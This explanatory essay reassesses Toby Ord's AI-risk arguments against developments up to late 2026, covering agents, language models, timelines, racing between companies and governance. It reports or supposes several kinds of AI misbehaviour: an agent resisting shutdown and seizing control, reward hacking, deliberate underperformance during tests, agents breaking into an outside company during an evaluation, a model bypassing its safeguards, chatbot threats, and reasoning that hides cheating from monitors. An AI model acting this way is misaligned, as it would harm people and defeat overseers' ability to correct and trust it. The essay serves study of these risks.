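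### The agent Ord feared in 2020

Ord's scenario starts with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward under a rule called the reward function. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way by playing against itself. According to Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from Ord's book, AlphaZero passed the best humans and conventional programs in less time than a professional takes to play two games.

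Ord argued that the same method would be dangerous in an agent better than people at almost everything. Human values are too complex to write down as a reward function, researchers could not yet infer them fully from how people behave, and people disagree about them. So the agent would end up with a flawed copy of human values, or a cruder goal such as profit or military victory, and would be extremely good at pursuing it.

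Such an agent would have a reason to resist interference. Suppose it earns one point an hour in a run of 100 hours, and its operators plan to switch it off after ten. If it lets them, it earns 10 points. If it tries to stop them, it earns 100 points if it succeeds, and none if it fails and is switched off at once. Resisting earns more points on average whenever the chance of success is above 10%. The calculation doesn't involve fear or a wish to live. It also gives an agent with a 5% chance of success a reason to cooperate until its chances improve.

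Ord applied this reasoning to other kinds of interference, in pages of the book reproduced in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. The agent would resist changes to its reward function, because they would lead it to earn less of what it currently counts as reward. It would gather money and computing power and eventually try to take control from humanity. It wouldn't need robots, since it could copy itself across the internet and pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for it.

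The argument extrapolates a long way from AlphaZero, which dealt only with board positions and never had to consider being switched off. It also assumes that an agent trained with reward will plan to get as much reward as possible. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to earn reward, which need not produce a system that cares about reward itself. In the book, Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative".

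### How language models learn

A language model first goes through pre-training. It sees some text, gives a probability to each word that might come next, and then gets the real word. Training adjusts it so that it would have given the real word a slightly higher probability. The usual measure of its error is:

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the real next word)

A language model that gave the actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a loss of 3 bits on that word. If that loss is typical, 10,000 words provide about 30,000 bits of correction. A system that learns only from wins and losses gets at most one bit from a game, however many moves it made.

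| | AlphaZero | Pre-trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Games against itself | Text written by people |
| Feedback | The result of each game | The real next word, every time |
| Training favours | Winning | Writing what a person would write |
| Information about human values | None | A vast amount |

The richer feedback helped language models improve quickly, and the variety of the text made them much more general. In May 2025, Ord told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he would call language models thousands of times more general than AlphaZero, though he said this was hard to quantify.

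### Are language models agents?

In his 2024 talk Ord said that language models were not inherently agents. A model that only predicts text isn't trying to bring anything about, so the scenario he had taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, did not directly apply. Ord called this "a big deal". He expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, but they would not have to. The first companies to develop human-level AI might keep it in a non-agent form and use it to make agents safer. Governments might ban advanced agents and still allow non-agent AI. Both possibilities lowered the risk.

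There were already reasons for doubt. More than a year before the talk, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) had argued that highly capable AI trained much like the best models of the time could learn to deceive people for higher reward and to pursue goals people would find very undesirable. ChatGPT had also gone through some reinforcement learning after its pre-training, in which people compared its possible answers and training moved it towards the ones they preferred. Ord later said that this gave it a little agency, but that it was still only thinking one move ahead.

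Starting in 2024, developers went much further. They gave language models problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer could check. They let the models write out long chains of reasoning and reinforced whatever led to a correct answer. Then they connected the models to web browsers and other software and trained them to complete long tasks. The resulting systems are agents in the ordinary sense because they take a series of actions in pursuit of a goal.

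Ord told 80,000 Hours that his talk had come at the "high water mark" of the changes he described and that some had since reversed. In a November 2025 podcast interview (*Toby Ord*), he said AI systems had become more like agents again. He found this "quite sad", because a system that works against the people checking it is not very safe.

Ord's statement about pre-trained models is still true, but companies now sell few systems that have only been pre-trained. A few people are trying to develop AI that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Most of the industry is building agents instead, because an assistant that can do a job is worth more than one that can only describe it. Most of the reduction in risk that Ord saw in the shift to language models in 2024 has therefore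 disappeared.

### Knowing about human values and caring about them

Ord's second claim, that language models have far more information about human ethics than game-playing systems did, has held up better. He estimated that language models had been trained on something like a trillion words, including novels in which characters judge one another's actions. The game-playing systems had nothing comparable. He told 80,000 Hours that when such a system fires at a figure on a screen, it isn't clear that it is doing anything like killing rather than making a move in a game. A language model can often say whether an action would upset someone, or answer an advanced question in moral philosophy. Ord therefore thought the problem had changed from giving AI systems enough information about ethics to "making them care".

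This should lower the risk, but perhaps by less than it first appears, because Ord had never assumed that a dangerous AI would be ignorant of what people wanted. Sceptics used to joke that his scenario needed a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted it to. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* includes his reply that the machine would understand that its goals differed from ours, and would deceive us for that reason. Researchers did not know how to build a system that would change its goals when it discovered the difference.

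Matthew Barnett and Yudkowsky argued about much the same point in 2023. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, Barnett described GPT-4's grasp of everyday morality as real progress on a problem that earlier writers had considered very hard. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them.

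The improvement is mostly in timing. In Ord's 2020 scenario, an AI might understand human values only once it was already powerful. Language models understood them while still weak, so developers can use that knowledge during training. In 2022 Anthropic published a method in which people write principles in plain English, a language model judges which of two answers fits them better, and its judgements serve as the reward. This partly addresses the problem that nobody could write a reward function for human values.

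But a judge can be fooled into rewarding answers that please without being helpful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and blamed the flattery partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

The same thing happens with programming tasks, where researchers call it reward hacking. A model that can't write a working program may find out which answers the tests expect and write a program that prints them. METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating this way in 2025. When METR asked the model whether its actions matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. This is a small, clear case of the gap Ord described, since the model could recognise the right behaviour but had done something else.

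Reward hacking shows that training on results alone rewards anything that produces the result, not that a model has a hidden wish for power. Developers can partly correct this problem with better tests and closer supervision. Ord compared reward hacking to *Taskmaster*, a television show in which contestants get credit for perverse solutions.

Other behaviour is harder to blame on careless tests. In 2025 Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, read o3's private reasoning during tests for deception. Ord told the podcast that the model often reasoned that it was probably being tested. In some cases, when told that it would not be released if it did too well at a task, it deliberately did badly. The researchers designed these situations to provoke deception, so the results are better evidence that a model can deceive than of how often this happens in ordinary use.

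In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored. No one had asked them to do this, and it went far beyond the limits of the exercise. The incident is much closer to the 2020 scenario than anything Ord could point to in his talk, because agents took unauthorised action in the real world in pursuit of something like reward. It still falls well short of an attempt to take lasting control, and the company found out within days.

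### Do abilities level off at the human level?

Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability, because nothing about that range matters to a machine. AlphaZero did this at chess. Ord argued in 2024 that the range does matter for language models, because they learn from human-written text. Their abilities would rise quickly towards human level and might then stop. That would lower the risk, since a system no more capable than the best people would find it harder to overpower everyone.

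The argument follows from the goal of pre-training. The average loss has two parts:

average loss = unpredictability of human writing + mismatch between the model and human writing

Training can reduce only the second part, at best to zero, and a model that reached zero would write just as people do.

However, predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023). For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is far harder. Scientific papers likewise report results that the researchers could not have predicted before the experiment. So perfect prediction would sometimes require more than human ability, though a real model may stop improving long before it reaches that point.

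Ord claimed that language models might not exceed the best humans in each area "without some new approach", but he also allowed for some exceptions. The models could already cover more subjects than any living person and write faster. He later gave the example of describing a topic in 26 words whose first letters run from A to Z, which some models can do at once and without corrections.

The new approach arrived within months, when developers combined pre-training with reinforcement learning. The effect is clearest in mathematics. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but five school students scored higher, with full marks. By the following July, an AI system had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. He believed that, for a given number of points on a flat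 surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that month, describes the disproof as connecting two areas of mathematics not previously known to be related, and Ord found it impressive.

In October 2026 OpenAI released another 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unpublished model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

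These results are hard to reconcile with a ceiling at the human level in mathematics, at least for proving things. But Ord told Wiblin (2026) that mathematicians also have to decide which of infinitely many true statements are interesting, and that they occasionally invent a whole new branch, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. In July 2026 Ord thought AI systems had not shown that they could do this at all, though he didn't claim that they never would. He also pointed out that calculators once took over work that had filled about half of a mathematician's time, and that nobody saw this as a sign that machines were about to overtake humanity.

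Mathematics is also unusually suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can often check the answer. By contrast, Ord says, an AI learning to run a café by the same method might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. The levelling-off argument may still hold for much messy work, but Ord can no longer rely on it as a general limit.

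### Has progress slowed down?

Ord also claimed in 2024 that even if new training methods took AI past the human level, progress might return to its earlier, slower speed. This would lower the risk by giving people more time to find and fix problems.

METR runs the best-known test. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

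| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a correction that reduced some recent values by up to a fifth. In the same data, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months. By this measure, progress sped up after Ord's talk.

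The measurements have limits. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it doesn't have enough long tasks. A success rate of one in two would also be useless for many jobs, and the time horizon shrinks quickly when the job demands more. Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task:

chance of success = 2^(−length of task / 50% time horizon)

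For a time horizon of 16 hours, the model gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about five hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Ord's *Writing* summarises later work that found agents do better than this on long tasks but worse on short ones, so the tasks they can complete with 99% reliability may be even shorter.

Ord had some good reasons to expect a slowdown. Pre-training seemed to run into trouble. According to press reports, OpenAI was disappointed by GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4. Companies then got much of their improvement from letting models work longer on each question. An early version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. He also argues that reinforcement learning gives models between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information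 per hour of training than pre-training, and that scaling it up brings much slower gains.

If this is right, recent progress depends on spending that can't keep growing at the same rate, and the slowdown may only be delayed. Expensive AI would also be safer at first. Ord gives the example of a system that companies expected to run for a dollar an hour but that costs $10,000 because all the improvement comes from longer thinking. Wiblin suggested that people could study such a system for years before it became cheap, and that the world wouldn't have the chips to run enough copies for a rebellion.

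A developer could get round this by letting a model think for a long time, training a new model to give the same answers at once, and repeating the process with the new model. A similar loop took AlphaZero far beyond human players at Go. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this exact method had perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, but that something like it had a substantial chance. So the return of reinforcement learning has made both a slowdown and a sudden acceleration easier to imagine.

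### Can people read what an AI is thinking?

A language model that reasons at length does so mostly in ordinary words, which its developers can read. AlphaZero's calculations were just numbers, and Ord's imagined agent would have hidden its plans until it was too late to stop it. Readable reasoning plays no part in the 2020 scenario or the 2024 talk, but in the July 2026 interview Ord called it an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage that earlier thinkers would have considered miraculous.

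Reading a model's reasoning has already proved useful. Apollo Research could tell from o3's reasoning that the model was doing badly on purpose. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

The written reasoning isn't always complete, though. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints into questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. So while a stated plan to cheat is strong evidence that a model has done something wrong, the absence of one is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Reading the reasoning probably works best on difficult tasks, which a model can't complete without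 writing out the important steps.

Developers could also destroy the advantage by accident. When Baker's team penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Ordinary reinforcement learning may do milder damage, since it rewards any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. Some of o3's reasoning already used words in strange ways that researchers struggled to interpret.

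Another threat to readable reasoning is a change in how models are designed. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model can do some of its reasoning by passing lists of numbers back to itself instead of words. This could be more efficient, but people could not read it. Ord thinks this kind of research could be among the most harmful ever conducted if it also made AI much more capable, and he wants it banned now. He believes companies are already reluctant to give up readable reasoning, and that agreements between them and whistleblower protections could strengthen that reluctance.

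More than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the opportunity "fragile" in a joint paper in July 2025. It is still fragile because the advantage depends largely on a few companies continuing to choose it, and they will be more tempted to drop it if the unreadable methods turn out to be much better.

### When does Ord expect transformative AI?

Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he considered transformative AI equally likely to arrive before or after 2038. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than 100, and he couldn't rule out nine months, so he prefers to sum up his view as "We don't know".

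In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) had argued in March that experts disagree so much that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. He discusses Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose forecast is among the earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he also gave a one-in-ten chance that it would take until after 2050. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. These definitions differ from Ord's, and a system could meet either one some time before it doubled the speed of science.

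A simple projection of METR's trend also gives earlier dates than Ord's. The table starts from a 16-hour time horizon in March 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year | 7.0 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 2029 | 2032 |

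To expect 2038 rather than these dates, one has to believe that the trend will slow down or that it leaves out something important. Ord thinks both are likely. Companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate, and there is only so much human writing to learn from. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to transformative AI, or whether any would be enough. AI has repeatedly mastered the test everyone was watching, and people have then noticed another ability it lacked. Ord says there may be one more such ability to master, or ten. He also thinks even a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate, without the experience to run a large company.

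The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will speed up its own development. Suppose that AI's abilities double in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes a fixed multiple k of the time the previous one took:

time for n doublings = 12 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) months

If k is 0.8, five doublings take 40 months, and under the formula an unlimited number would fit within 60 months. Some physical limit would stop this, but it is what people mean by an intelligence explosion. If k is 1.2, five doublings take 89 months and progress keeps slowing. k falls as AI researchers get better and rises as problems get harder.

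Ord considers an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely. AI systems can already do much of the programming, but he doubts that programming is what limits progress. Research also requires choosing the right experiments and coming up with new ideas, which he has not seen AI do. If progress came mainly from trying many small changes and keeping the ones that work, an explosion would be much more likely. Even a temporary acceleration would worry him, because safety work could fall behind and society might not experience the smaller accidents that would otherwise teach it to be careful. A deceptive model that helped design its successor could also pass on its goals.

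Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI depends partly on timelines. It combined a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance of then losing control. His 2026 range implies a nearly 90% chance that transformative AI will arrive within a hundred years. The two definitions are not identical, but replacing the 50% with 90% and keeping the 20% raises the risk from 10% to 18%. The risk would stay at 10% only if the chance of losing control had fallen to about 11%.

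When 80,000 Hours asked Ord in May 2025 whether his 1 in 10 estimate of existential risk from AI had gone up or down, he said he wasn't sure. He thought humanity had been lucky that language models learned from people and were not agents by default, but nobody had steered the technology that way to make it safer. By then, developers were already training the models to act as agents.

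## Did competition between AI companies outweigh the new attention from governments?

Besides the shift to language models, Ord considered the racing between AI companies, which he called bad, and the improved governance, which he called good. He judged the overall picture for AI "mixed". That was reasonable in February 2024, though much of the good news consisted of promises. The American government has since dropped several of those promises, and the race has grown. In 2026 the leading companies paused some of their work and asked for legal limits, but no American law yet requires them to slow down.

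### How a race raises the risk

Suppose that two companies, A and B, have each built a new AI model. Each can release it now or spend six more months testing it. If they make the same choice, each earns 5 from the market. If only one releases early, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. But each early release adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost the world 1,000, including 50 for each company. So every early release costs each company 1 on average (0.02 × 50), no matter which of them made it. With these invented numbers, the results are:

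| | B tests first | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Each company gains 2 by releasing early, whether or not the other tests. Both therefore release early and get 3, although each would get 5 if both tested. The rest of the world does much worse, because two early releases bring a 4% chance of an accident in which it loses 900, an average loss of 36.

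Each company's decision comes down to one comparison:

release early if: gain from going first > added chance of an accident × the company's own loss

In the example, 3 is greater than 1, but a fine of more than 2 for releasing early would make testing the better choice for both companies. Testing would also be the better choice if each company believed an accident would cost it more than 150. Its managers might believe this if they thought the accident could kill them too.

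The companies might also cooperate without a law, because they release new models repeatedly. If each tests only as long as the other does, a company that breaks the arrangement gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and expects to compete with it for years.

Ord described a threat to that expectation in July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. When progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays a year behind. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, the first company to benefit might make five years of progress in one. Going first would then bring an enormous gain, and there might be no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

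In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of a race to build AI, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

### Microsoft, Google and the Bing chatbot

Ord's first evidence for racing is the cost of computing. He said that training a large language model takes so much computing power that a leading laboratory could no longer be a nonprofit or a rich company's side project. Laboratories that had been cautious and rather academic came to depend on corporate partners, who wanted quick products and more control over the research. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and reportedly another $10 billion in early 2023.

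On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, hoping to win users from Google. Ord said in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4 that had not been through all of OpenAI's safety training, and that Microsoft's own safety training wasn't very good. In long conversations the chatbot revealed that its internal name was Sydney. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

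It could also search the web and find conversations that people had posted and articles that journalists had written about it. It threatened to expose one journalist for war crimes he had not committed and to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

Ord thought the chatbot was simulating a character who makes threats rather than really seeking revenge, and it had no means of carrying the threats out. The episode is better evidence about Microsoft, which released a product it did not understand and then, in Ord's view, tried to brazen it out. Microsoft lost little by this, like the company in the example that releases early and leaves most of the risk to others.

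Google also hurried, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, the day before the Bing launch. Its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that week after an advertisement showed Bard getting a fact wrong. In April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Ord said the merger was meant to focus the labs on building ever larger language models and putting them straight into products.

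He also said that Bing had become a real challenge to Google in search, but Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that Bing had gained less than one percentage point of the market in a year. This hardly weakens his argument, because companies race based on what they expect to win.

### What governments had done by February 2024

Ord dated governments' new attention to AI from October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. ChatGPT came out the following month and showed the public how far AI had come. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, soon made a similar statement.

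That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. The American and British governments each set up an AI safety institute. Ord called all this an amazing shift in the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in politics can discuss without seeming absurd.

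These measures put few obligations on AI companies. The executive order required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model of the time had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not let the government stop a release. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to cooperate but set no specific limits. The institutes could test a model before its release only if its developer agreed.

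The export controls had real force, but they are hard to classify as governance because they were partly a move in a race between countries, and they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. But if they keep Chinese companies further behind, American companies have more time to be careful.

### What became of those measures

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The summits continued, but safety became less prominent. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. India held the AI Impact Summit a year later.

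The institutes also changed their names, Britain's to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Their work suggests a smaller retreat than the new names do. The Next Web reported that the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, before its release and published worrying results in September 2026. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, stayed at the American agency as head of safety until 2026 (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

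The United States tightened its chip controls in 2023 and 2024, then began to loosen them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. HotHardware reported that Nvidia still assumed no data-centre sales to China in its August 2026 forecast.

Ord didn't mention the strongest law now in force, the EU's AI Act, although European negotiators had agreed on its outline two months before his talk. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. In July 2026 the EU postponed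 the act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*.

American states have also passed AI safety laws. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the gain from being first with a leading model, though bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

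On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police". Without a penalty for breaking it, the accord doesn't change the payoffs in the table. But voluntary cooperation requires each company to know whether its rivals are keeping their word, and honest audits could show this.

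According to Axios, the United States and China agreed that same week to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Neither country has accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

### Did the race do what Ord feared?

Ord worried that the large companies would push laboratories into riskier releases, resist helpful regulation and make it harder to stop if a system seemed too dangerous. The money at stake has grown. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic now answers to public shareholders as well as corporate partners. It went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

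Two companies have also weakened their safety rules because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind without stopping anyone else, but it means the pledge no longer applies when competition is closest.

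Ord's fear about regulation came true at first. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

By November 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were proposing a cap on how far superintelligent systems may surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards before each increase, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* They also asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones, which is the problem shown in the payoff table.

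### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, despite Ord's worry that they would find it hard. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported. In September, an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which Business Standard says set it back against competitors. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

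The break in releases was short. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google had new models too.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees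 are following.

Amodei also wants a law that would require independent testing and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous models, and the waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these steps would slow things down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he gives these median delays:

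| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. These figures come from one group's model of a process nobody has seen, and he stresses that the uncertainty is large. But even without the model, there is reason to expect a small effect, because delaying the start of one training run doesn't put off capabilities by much if the company keeps making the discoveries that the run will use.

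The pause is also hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share offering in October. The delay is probably real, according to the post, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

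Anthropic says it competes at the frontier so that its good practices will spread to other companies. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competing there also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence. According to WPXI, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

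### Was "mixed" the right verdict?

When Ord spoke, AI companies were already racing, but most of the governance was still to come. He could treat the two as roughly balanced only by expecting governments to follow through. He had some reason to, since the United States was carrying out its executive order on AI and the European Union was about to pass its AI law. But in December 2023 Trump had already promised to cancel the order if he won the election. Ord's verdict of "mixed" was defensible, but government follow-through was more doubtful than he suggested.

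Competition then outweighed governance through 2025, at least in the United States, where most of the leading companies are. Trump revoked the order, which removed Ord's main example of American regulation. The shift in public debate has lasted much better. It was news in 2023 when the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, but in 2026 they were proposing legal limits on their own products, and two of the companies had paused training. How much this should change Ord's estimate depends partly on how much of it he expected in 2020.

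### Why Ord wants a moratorium

In July 2026 Ord argued for an international moratorium on superintelligence, by which he means systems that completely dwarf human intellectual powers. He would still allow AI to advance some distance beyond today's systems. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends by itself, while a moratorium stays in place until people decide there is a good case for lifting it.

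Ord signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Years earlier, he, Altman and Amodei had all signed a set of principles saying that people should plan for advanced AI with care in proportion to its importance. Ord says that by 2023 the laboratories' safety teams had about ten people each, which was nowhere near enough.

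Ord argues that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among the eight billion people alive, a toll he compares to the Second World War's. Yet far less effort goes into preventing extinction than went into fighting that war. He also argues that creating superintelligence requires broad consent. It could change life for everyone who will ever live, so he thinks a few companies in California should not create it while fewer than half the people on Earth think it's a good idea.

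Ord thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree to this. If leaders in both countries believe that superintelligence might kill their own children, each has a selfish reason to prevent it. Their own potential loss would then outweigh the benefit of going first.

Ord also thinks that the alternative, in which the United States builds superintelligence first and uses it to disarm China, would fail. China would see that its nuclear weapons were about to become useless and have a strong reason to threaten war before that happened. Ord compares this to President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike before the shield was finished.

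Each side would have to check that the other was complying. Ord suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power. His favourite precedent comes from the Cold War, when the United States cut up bombers and left the pieces in the open for the other side to see. Similarly, each country could bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test the other's to make sure they worked, and then destroy them all or give them to an international organisation for humanitarian work.

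### The main objections

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, doubted that governments would become frightened enough. Ord replied that he had followed the early COVID-19 figures closely and cancelled his American book tour, but was only about two weeks ahead of everyone else. He thinks that if AI becomes dangerous gradually, people will notice without special foresight.

This is one of the weaker parts of Ord's case. In 2024 he concluded from COVID-19 that unity lasts a few months and then gives way to political division. He also accepts that AI research might speed up so much that the gradual stage never happens. Christiano thinks progress is likely to become much faster within a year or two, and that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop quickly later.

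Distrust is another obstacle. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Ord that American diplomats who have negotiated with China are extremely jaded, and that military officials who hear of a dangerous new technology want to have it first. Ord replied that none of those negotiators has dealt with anything so important. Those stakes give them a reason to try harder, but also make cheating more tempting and misjudging the other side more dangerous.

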